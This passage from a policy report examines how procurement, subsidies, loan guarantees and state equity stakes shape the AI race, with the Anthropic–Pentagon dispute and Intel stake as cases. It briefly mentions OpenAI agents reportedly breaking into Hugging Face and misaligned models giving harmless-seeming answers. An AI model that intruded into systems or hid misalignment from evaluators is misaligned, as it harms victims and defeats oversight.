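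By September both were replacing Anthropic. Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, Palantir's military software, preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael was not a neutral judge, however, and an official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was paying for Claude at home, saying that it took 20 minutes to do work that took four hours on government systems. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company.

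If the Pentagon wants to use AI for these two purposes, Anthropic's refusal therefore did not prevent it for long. When one developer restricts how its AI is used, a competitor can take its place, just as it can when one developer slows down.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Congress assigned challenges under one of the laws to a court in Washington.

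In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and that they had done so without first giving it a hearing. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

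The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

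The rulings differ mostly because the laws differ. As Bot Mutiny explains, the majority read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person", friendly or not, might manipulate a product to deny its function, so Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. The judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. On free speech, however, the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

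The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same technical facts. The Pentagon had initially argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found that it could not, because a model the military already has does not change. The D.C. Circuit replied that the military needs new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each one through training. The D.C. Circuit's view seems to better explain a developer's power over its customers. Anthropic cannot switch off the model the Pentagon already has, but it decides what the next one will do, and a buyer that insists on new models within 30 days becomes more dependent on that decision.

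Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion and was never meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands,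 but the one under the older law does not. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Who should define acceptable use

The government bases its argument on accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war but have no say over a company's usage policy. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

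As an example, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. This objection applies to granting exceptions by phone and has less force against a flat prohibition, which a commander can plan around.

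Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two prohibitions. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake would do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind, so limiting the government to lawful uses would still permit too much. For example, a government analyst who once had to choose whom to investigate could use AI to examine everyone.

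The argument about weapons is the stronger of the two for letting a company decide. Whether a model is reliable enough for a task is a technical question, and its developer knows a good deal about how it fails, though the Pentagon also learns about this from its own tests. A company has no special standing to answer the political question of how much surveillance the law should allow. Yet a company that declines to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong does not make law for anyone else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that a dissatisfied government can simply not buy the model.

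Both sides could have accepted that. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The designation went further by penalizing refusal even for a company willing to lose the contract. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

This also matters for loss of control, although neither prohibition is about it. If a developer found signs of misalignment in a model the military was waiting for and refused to deliver it, the developer's motive would not protect it from designation on the majority's reading. A court might well treat a safety delay differently from a lasting restriction on use, but the developer would have to decide without knowing whether it would.

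### Mythos and the employees

The government kept working with Anthropic while fighting the company in court. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced its restricted release of Mythos, which it had already briefed senior officials on at several agencies. Amodei held talks at the White House on April 17, and news outlets reported around that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to search for weaknesses in Chinese networks, even though it is part of the Pentagon, which had officially declared Anthropic's products a security risk.

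Judge Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also shows that a developer can gain power over its customer by offering a capability that nobody else does. Michael could replace Claude for ordinary military work because ChatGPT and Grok were good enough, but the agencies that wanted Mythos evidently thought it worth an exception. The government was also divided in other ways. In September the Pentagon had to reaffirm its blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

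Employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities. Staff have sometimes changed a company's policy on military work, as when Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. The 2026 briefs did not stop OpenAI from taking over Anthropic's work. An employee protest can make one developer withdraw, but it has little effect on the government if another developer is ready to sell.

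### Whether a buyer sets the pace

The Pentagon made demands of Anthropic only about the use of finished models. It did not ask the company to train faster, release sooner or skip a safety test. The 30-day rule starts when a developer chooses to publish a model, so a developer can wait six months to release one without breaking any condition.

A state that is only a customer could still speed up training by rewarding whichever developer leads, but at present the reward is too small to make much difference. In Gan's baseline, the racing hurdle is 8.25 percent a month. If government contracts added 0.3 percent to everything the developers stand to gain, and all of it went to the winner, the hurdle would rise to 8.27 percent.

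Now suppose that the government spends enough to raise what the developers stand to gain by half. If it gives all the extra money to the winner, the hurdle rises to 10.75 percent. If it divides the money equally among the three developers, whoever finishes first, the hurdle falls to 5.75 percent, because a smaller share of their income then depends on winning. A very large buyer could therefore speed up or slow down the race by how it divides its orders. The Pentagon's present policy combines both approaches. Michael wants several suppliers, which spreads the money, but he wants them because the lead changes every month, and the 30-day criterion favors whoever has the newest model.

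Dependence on one buyer would affect how an AI developer works as well as how much it could earn. A defense ministry pays fighter aircraft makers for much of their development work in advance and sets specifications and delivery dates. An AI developer would be in a similar position if the state paid for training runs before they began, or became the only permitted customer for the strongest models. The second arrangement is easier to imagine than it was a few years ago. If developers kept more of their best models off the public market, as Anthropic did with Mythos, government agencies would make up a larger share of the remaining customers.

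Procurement can also affect training more quickly, through a developer's suppliers. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and they supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Read literally, Hegseth's order of February 27 would have barred both from dealing with Anthropic. That could have crippled Anthropic's training, even though the military accounted for only a tiny part of its sales. Judge Lin set the order aside, and the D.C. Circuit upheld only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. If the order had survived, it would have slowed Anthropic as a punishment and left its competitors free to continue.

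### The five questions

1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* The developer does. The Pentagon decides only how soon it adopts a model after release.
2. *Who bears the losses?* Investors bear the developer's financial losses, and the government risks only what it has paid. Soldiers, civilians and people under surveillance bear much of the harm if a model fails or officials misuse it, and they are not parties to the contract.
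3. *Who can order a stop?* The buyer can stop its own use, and the developer can refuse to supply the next version. Neither can stop a competitor's training.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* Hegseth's strategy is explicitly about a race with military adversaries, while the developers that sell to him still compete with one another. Since they also set the pace, procurement on the present scale does not convert the commercial race.
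5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* It might, but it could match ordinary procurement by buying models from its own companies. The use of Mythos against a rival's networks is more provocative than the purchase of office software, because it gives that rival a military reason to want an equally capable model.

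## Subsidies and loan guarantees

A government can help an AI developer without buying anything from it, by paying part of its costs or promising to repay its lenders if it defaults. A $10 billion subsidy costs taxpayers $10 billion whether the developer succeeds or not. A guarantee on a $10 billion loan costs them nothing if the developer repays, and possibly the whole sum plus interest if it doesn't.

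Subsidies and loan guarantees affect a developer's behavior differently. A subsidy makes an input such as chips or electricity cheaper, so the developer buys more of it. A loan guarantee changes who loses money if a plan fails, which can change the plan the developer chooses.

### Public money for chips and computing

In the United States, the best-known subsidies go to chip factories. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress set aside $39 billion for grants to these factories and related plants. Intel won up to $7.9 billion of this, and the government later converted the grants it had not yet paid into Intel shares. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips, won $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) puts the Act's value to the chip industry at $280 billion, but most of that total is for general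 scientific research.

A tax credit now covers 35 percent of what a company invests in a chip factory, and a company that owes no tax can take the credit in cash. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter and put the investment planned for the company's Stargate data centers at over $400 billion in three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth $140 billion, more than three times the budget for chip grants.

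Data centers already get other tax relief. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them. Companies get the tax saving sooner, but it is no larger, and it helps a profitable cloud company more than a developer with no profits to tax. More than thirty states also waive sales tax on data-center equipment. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, gave up $928 million this way in fiscal 2023, when the industry was much smaller than it is now.

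European governments spend more of their money on computers that researchers and startups can use cheaply or for free. Britain paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which public and private investors would finance together. The fund equals about 3 percent of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. European public funding can therefore help smaller developers get started, but it is too small to keep a developer at the frontier.

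None of these subsidies depends on how safely a developer works. How much they speed up AI depends partly on what is scarce. When chips and power are hard to get, a tax break for the companies that buy them mostly helps those companies bid up prices, so much of the money goes to the sellers. Subsidies to suppliers do increase the world's computing power, but only after years of construction.

### When cheaper computing buys safety

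A developer can spend cheaper computing power on safety research as well as on stronger models, so a subsidy might make AI safer or more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out what decides between the two. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning a race, and safety, which reduces its chance of causing a disaster:

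p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster. For example, s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. X_p and X_s are the computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power.

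The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, a 1 percent gain in performance makes a system about 1 percent less safe unless the developer does more safety work.

Suppose computing power becomes so cheap that a developer doubles the amount it uses for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies s by 2^α, but the better performance divides s by 2^(θβ). The system becomes safer only if θ is smaller than α/β.

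If α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, the dividing line is θ = 1. When θ is 0.5, doubling both amounts raises the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to about 83 percent. When θ is 2, doubling them lowers the chance from 80 to about 74 percent, even though the developer is doing twice as much safety work.

A real developer might not keep the same split. Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when they let two identical competitors choose the split that suited them best. They tested the result numerically at many values but did not prove it.

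Nobody knows whether θ is above or below the line for today's AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which suggests θ may be low. But the experiment measured whether models gave harmful answers, and a misaligned model can give harmless ones. If misalignment becomes harder to detect and correct as models improve, as Gan assumes, θ could be well above the line for misalignment, the risk that matters most here.

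### Subsidies for a single developer

A government could instead subsidize only one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, the other developers have almost no chance of winning, so the favored developer can spend heavily on safety. In the model, the probability of disaster then falls toward zero. A smaller subsidy can raise it, because it intensifies the race without ending it.

This result assumes that only winning has value and that this value is fixed. A developer that also gained from having stronger AI sooner would still hurry somewhat, even with no serious competitor. The policy would also concentrate a great deal of power in one company.

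Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing the more careful of two developers improves safety if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the other developer wrongly believes that safety is very easy to achieve. If the two differ only somewhat, the subsidy can reduce safety because the less careful developer cuts corners to keep up. If one developer is more careful because it fears a disaster more, it is often better to subsidize the other. The subsidized developer then faces less competitive pressure and spends more on safety, while its competitor is too worried about a disaster to cut many corners in response.

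A government would have trouble using these findings to pick a developer, because it would need to know how each developer's beliefs affect its spending. But the findings are a reason to distrust the argument that public money for a "responsible" lab must reduce risk.

### Paying only for safety work

A subsidy for safety work alone avoids the problem of θ. In the example above, a developer that doubled its safety work and left performance unchanged would raise its chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 85 percent, whether θ was 0.5 or 2. Jensen and colleagues do not model this kind of subsidy, because developers in their model pay the same price for computing power whether they use it for safety or performance.

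In practice the benefit would be smaller. A developer that had already planned to spend $2 billion on safety could accept $1 billion of public money for it and move $1 billion of its own to training stronger models. The government could limit this by paying only for spending above an agreed baseline, but it would have to check how the developer used its chips, which can do either kind of work. The developer might also speed up in response, as in Gan's model, which would offset part of the benefit.

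A government could also attach conditions to a general subsidy. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on discounted computing power for developers that commit to a level of safety. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies tell the government about the AI systems they use internally in exchange for access to energy and better security. This could help prevent loss of control, because a developer's most capable systems run inside the company before anyone else can examine them.

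The US government already has leverage over AI developers because it controls the power for a huge data-center site in southern Ohio, which Japan is funding under a trade deal. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get the power, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had shown interest. With that much competition, the government could have demanded safety commitments from whichever company received it.

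### The "backstop" dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company wanted banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help finance its infrastructure, according to Newsio (2025). She said a guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let OpenAI take on more debt against its equity, Storyboard18 reported.

Critics asked why taxpayers should bear the risks of a private company. Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers (Tom's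 Hardware, 2025). On November 7, officials said that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Lehane's letter, sent nine days before Friar spoke, made the denials look less complete. It asked the government for grants, loans and loan guarantees as well as the wider tax credit. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited it in a November 18 letter to the White House, writing that OpenAI had requested guarantees that could prop up its own data centers (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). But the passage on guarantees in Lehane's letter concerns manufacturers of materials and parts, such as copper and transformers. OpenAI would have benefited indirectly from cheaper and faster supplies, but taxpayers would not have been liable for its debts. Only the tax credit would have put public money directly into AI data centers.

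Warren's larger concern was that OpenAI might be tying itself so closely to the rest of the economy that the government would have to rescue it. She noted that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three times its revenue. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) answered this kind of worry by arguing that technology companies are not like banks and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He was right that ChatGPT users cannot start a bank run, but a developer that borrows heavily can still hurt banks, pension funds and suppliers when it fails, and AI companies have borrowed far more since he wrote.

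### What governments and Nvidia have backed since

Since the dispute, the federal government has put large sums into the electricity that AI needs. The Energy Department's lending office has more than $250 billion in loan authority, and its director lists "winning the global AI race" among its purposes, according to the department's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). On the day Warren sent her letter, the office closed a loan to restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to the department's *Learn more about Loans*.

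Other loans followed. McDermott and Daly (2026), in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, and Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, link two of them directly to demand from data centers. Walton (2026) reports the most recent in *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW*.

| Borrower | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
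| Southern Company | $26.5 billion | Over 16 gigawatts of new or upgraded power, mainly for Georgia and Alabama |
| Developers of ten large reactors | $17.5 billion, conditional | Parts that take years to make |
| Constellation and Alliant | $10.1 billion | 3.7 gigawatts, partly from upgrades to existing plants |
| AEP Texas | $3.26 billion | About 100 transmission projects |
| American Electric Power | $1.6 billion | Transmission lines in five states |
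| Constellation | $1 billion | Restart of the Crane plant |

These come to about $60 billion, and none of the borrowers is an AI developer. Most are direct loans, which expose taxpayers to the same risk as guarantees because the Treasury loses money if the borrower defaults. The risk is probably lower than it would be with OpenAI, since utilities can usually raise their customers' bills. If the expected data centers never opened, households might therefore pay for the unused power plants before taxpayers did. Loans for slow projects will have little effect on the current race. For example, McDermott and Daly report that the ten reactors should start operating in the mid-2030s.

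OpenAI got its guarantee from Nvidia. Gardizy and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the two companies were discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio site. OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so Nvidia's support would let the site's developer, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, borrow more cheaply. By August the guarantee had shrunk to $105 billion and covered a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, 2026; Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

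Nvidia attached conditions to its guarantee. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the site, and the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way. A government could similarly make a guarantee conditional on safety requirements.

### How a guarantee changes the choice of plan

Suppose a developer borrows 100 for a year when a safe loan earns 4 percent. It can follow a fast plan, with a 60 percent chance of yielding 180, or a careful plan, with an 80 percent chance of yielding 150. If either plan fails, only 40 remains, and the lenders take it.

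On average, the fast plan yields 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 40 = 124, and the careful plan yields 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 40 = 128. The careful plan is worth more in total.

Without a guarantee, lenders must expect to get back 104, as they would from a safe loan. If the developer follows the fast plan, failure contributes 16 to the expected repayment, so success must contribute the other 88. The plan has a 0.6 probability of success, so lenders demand 88/0.6, or 146.7, if it succeeds. The owners then keep 33.3, which gives them an expected payoff of 0.6 × 33.3 = 20. With the careful plan, lenders demand only 120 if it succeeds. The owners then keep 30 and have an expected payoff of 24, so they choose the careful plan.

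Now suppose the government guarantees the whole debt without charging a fee or setting conditions. Lenders accept 104 because they will get it whatever happens. The owners expect 0.6 × (180 − 104) = 45.6 from the fast plan and 0.8 × (150 − 104) = 36.8 from the careful one, so they switch to the fast plan.

If the developer fails, taxpayers pay the lenders 104 and recover 40, for a loss of 64. The taxpayers' expected loss is 25.6 under the fast plan and 12.8 under the careful plan. The guarantee raises the owners' expected earnings by the same amounts, so it helps them twice as much under the fast plan, which is twice as likely to fail.

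The result without a guarantee depends on whether lenders can hold the developer to its plan. If they lent on terms meant for the careful plan but could not enforce it, the owners could switch to the fast plan and expect 36 instead of 24. Lenders who foresaw this would charge 146.7 from the start, and the owners would then choose the fast plan. Debt can therefore encourage risk even without government help. Lenders have a reason to inspect the developer's work and write restrictions into the loan, but a full guarantee removes that reason.

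### Fees, partial cover and safety conditions

The government can change the owners' choice by changing the terms. The table shows what they expect to earn from each plan.

| Terms of the guarantee | Fast plan | Careful plan | Owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 20 | 24 | Careful |
| Full cover, free | 45.6 | 36.8 | Fast |
| Full cover, fee of 10 for either plan | 35.6 | 26.8 | Fast |
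| Full cover, fee equal to taxpayers' expected loss | 20 | 24 | Careful |
| Half of lenders' losses covered, free | 36 | 31.1 | Fast |
| One tenth of lenders' losses covered, free | 24 | 25.6 | Careful |
| Full cover for the careful plan only, free | 20 | 36.8 | Careful |

A flat fee that the owners pay at the start compensates taxpayers without affecting the owners' choice of plan, because it reduces both results equally. A flat fee due only if the developer succeeds makes the fast plan even more attractive, because the owners pay it less often under that plan. For the owners to choose the careful plan again, the fee must be at least 8.8 higher for the fast plan. The government must then be able to tell which plan the developer is following, which is hard when the plans differ in how thoroughly the developer tests its models.

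Partial cover leaves lenders with some of the loss, so they still charge more for a riskier plan. But the cover has to be small, because in this example the owners switch to the fast plan once the government covers about 17 percent of the lenders' losses. The threshold depends on the example's numbers, but leaving lenders with half the risk may not be enough to prevent the switch.

A safety condition works most directly, because the developer loses the guarantee if it takes the fast plan. But a developer with a full guarantee might secretly follow the fast plan anyway. If the owners lose everything when an inspector catches them, cheating becomes unprofitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 19 percent. If the penalty were only a fine, inspectors would have to be much more reliable.

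A guarantee also gives the government a conflict of interest in enforcing the conditions. If an order to stop made the developer fail, the government would have to cover the guaranteed debt, which in the example would cost taxpayers 64. Officials who discovered a dangerous model would therefore have a financial reason to let the company keep selling it. The terms of a guarantee should specify in advance who pays for a safety delay, for instance by extending the loan while the delay lasts.

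In the example, failure means that the developer cannot repay its debt, which can happen even if its AI is safe. A profitable developer can also lose control of a model. But if a plan is fast partly because it skips safety tests, the harm to outsiders matters too. Suppose every failure also causes 100 in harm to other people. The fast plan's total value falls to 84 and the careful plan's to 108, so the careful plan's advantage grows from 4 to 24. Owners and lenders don't take this harm into account, and a fee that covers only the expected loss on the loan doesn't include it.

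A guarantee can also make a developer that is short of cash more patient. This benefit is largest when the company is solvent and the shortage is temporary. The owners of a company close to failure have little of their own money left to lose, so a guarantee without conditions may finance a larger gamble.

### The Lockheed guarantee

The US government's loan guarantees for Lockheed show how a government can protect its own money and still prolong a wasteful contest. In 1971 the aircraft maker was close to bankruptcy after heavy losses on military contracts and the collapse of Rolls-Royce, which was building the engines for its new TriStar airliner. Congress authorized guarantees of up to $250 million on new bank loans, in a bill that passed the Senate by a single vote.

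Under the fairly strict terms of the guarantee, Lockheed paid fees and could not pay dividends on its common stock while the guaranteed loans were outstanding. A board made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the program. By 1977, Lockheed no longer needed the guarantee, and the government had earned roughly $30 million from it.

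The TriStar itself never made money. It competed with McDonnell Douglas's very similar DC-10 for a market too small for both, and Lockheed gave up making airliners in the 1980s. By keeping Lockheed in business, the government had kept an extra competitor in the market. Guaranteeing the debts of a struggling AI developer could do the same, and in Gan's model an extra developer makes all developers less willing to wait.

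A guarantee for an AI developer would also be harder to supervise than Lockheed's. The board overseeing Lockheed's guarantee could check cash, debts and aircraft orders, but supervisors of an AI developer would also have to judge whether its systems might escape its control.

### Bailouts that nobody has promised

Lenders may expect a rescue even if the government has never offered one. In the example, if they expect a 20 percent chance that the government will repay them in full after a failure, they charge the same interest as if it had guaranteed 20 percent of their losses. That is enough to make the owners choose the fast plan. An expected bailout encourages risk in the same way as a formal guarantee, but the developer pays no fee for it and accepts no conditions.

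Sacks's 2025 promise was meant to prevent this expectation, and his reasoning is persuasive for a single company. If OpenAI failed alone, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google. His reasoning is less persuasive if several developers fail together after a fall in demand or a financial panic, because there might be no healthy competitor to replace them.

Events in November 2026 probably made a rescue seem more likely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationships with subordinates and with a woman whom US officials suspected of spying for China. Technology stocks fell, and President Trump pressed the company's board to reinstate Huang, which it did on November 23. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Huang's allies had used that phrase to describe his importance to the US economy. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen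 Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) says Trump worried about the stock market and about falling behind China if a Chinese company hired Huang.

Trump spent no public money on Nvidia, so this was not a bailout. But lenders saw a president intervene in a private company within days because its troubles had frightened investors. Nvidia has also guaranteed debts for OpenAI's data centers. It made a profit of $64.9 billion in a single quarter, and at that rate it could cover the $105 billion in about five months. But the guarantee would probably come due in a general AI slump, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling too. If the government then rescued Nvidia, taxpayers would indirectly be supporting the debts that Sacks had said they would not cover.

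Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a bailout has already begun in less visible forms. They borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief and protection from competition. Their main example is a bill to speed up energy and data-center projects, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. They also cite the SEC's decision to exempt some data-center debt from its rules, which makes that debt easier to sell throughout the financial system.

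The word "bailout" is too broad when it covers every policy that helps an industry. Faster permits would help profitable companies as much as failing ones. The SEC exemption is closer to a bailout, because if more people held a developer's debt, its failure would hurt more of them and increase the pressure for a rescue. Another of Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's examples matters more for AI safety. On November 12 the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The two say this would protect developers after incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A limit on liability moves the cost of an AI system's actions from its developer to the victims, just as a loan guarantee moves the cost of default to taxpayers.

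The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to commit in advance to rejecting public money for the industry under all circumstances. Such a promise would discourage risky lending if lenders believed it, but they have reason to doubt it. A government that rules out a rescue before a crisis may change its mind when pensions and jobs are at stake. A more believable policy might set the terms of any rescue beforehand, so that shareholders lose their investment, lenders take part of the loss and the government gains authority over the company's safety decisions.

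### The five questions

1. *Who decides the pace and the release date?* The developer does under both arrangements. A subsidy may let it train larger models sooner, and a guarantee may lead it to choose a riskier plan. The state gets a say only if it writes one into the terms.
2. *Who bears the losses?* With a subsidy, taxpayers lose a fixed amount and investors bear the rest. With a guarantee, taxpayers bear the lenders' losses, while the owners can still lose what they invested. The public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe in either case.
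3. *Who can order a stop?* Neither arrangement gives the state this power over a developer, let alone over its competitors. It can withhold the next payment of a subsidy. After it signs a guarantee, it may have to pay for the consequences of a stop that it orders under some other law.
4. *Is the rival to be beaten a company or a state?* Companies still compete with one another, although they often ask for public money in the name of a race with China. Lehane's letter warned of an "electron gap" because China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. Since the developers set the pace, neither subsidies nor guarantees convert the commercial race by themselves.
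5. *Would a rival government answer with a program of its own?* It could easily match subsidies for chips and power, and China already supports its own computing industry. A guarantee for one developer's debts is less likely to provoke a response, unless the rival sees it as a sign that the government has chosen a national champion and will not let it lose.

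## Equity stakes

Shares, unlike a loan guarantee alone, let a government profit from a company it has helped. When the US government rescued Chrysler, it also received warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), and taxpayers made a good profit on them. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks federal shareholdings at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives this example in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion with Patterson and Mallaby.

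Hillman treats shares as payment for public money. This argument doesn't fit the stakes in AI developers that politicians and OpenAI proposed in 2026, because the companies would have given the shares away or surrendered them as a tax.

### What comes with a share

An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and a vote at shareholder meetings, though a company can separate the two, as Anthropic does. Shareholders rarely vote on a training budget or a release date. Directors can decide these matters or replace the executive who does, so a board seat usually gives more influence than a small block of votes. A veto lets its holder block certain decisions but not choose the alternatives.

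| Holding | Claim on profits | Say over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9 percent | Votes, but almost always with the board; no board seat |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions |
| Research awards to four companies, October 2026 | A minority stake | None |
| OpenAI's reported offer, July 2026 | 5 percent | Unsettled |
| Senator Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50 percent | Half the votes and equal representation on the board |

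The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel in return for approving the company's merger with Nippon Steel of Japan. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned its chief executive that the president would use the veto that comes with the share. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI companies. Chinese authorities already hold golden shares in some technology companies.

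That veto kept a plant running. In an AI developer, a veto's effect on the speed of development would depend on which decisions it covered. The government could use a veto over releases to delay a model, but a veto over cuts in computing budgets could prevent a developer from slowing down.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each. The money, about $8.9 billion, came from chip grants not yet paid to Intel and a program for secure military chips. By October 27, 2026, the shares were worth about $40.6 billion, according to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026).

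Intel described the government as a passive owner, with no board seat and no special right to information. But the government got a five-year warrant for another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. At the October price, using the warrant would cost Intel's other shareholders more than $16 billion. The warrant can therefore discourage Intel from selling that business, even if the government never casts a vote.

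Officials also helped Intel in ways the deal did not require. Mallaby cites a New York Times account that Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. The calls may not explain much of the rise in Intel's share price, but they show that a government can use its power to favor a company it partly owns, even as a passive shareholder.

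Patterson describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs argue that the government needs permission from Congress to become part owner of a listed company. If that argument succeeds, it could also prevent a president from taking stakes in AI developers on his own authority.

### Three versions of public ownership

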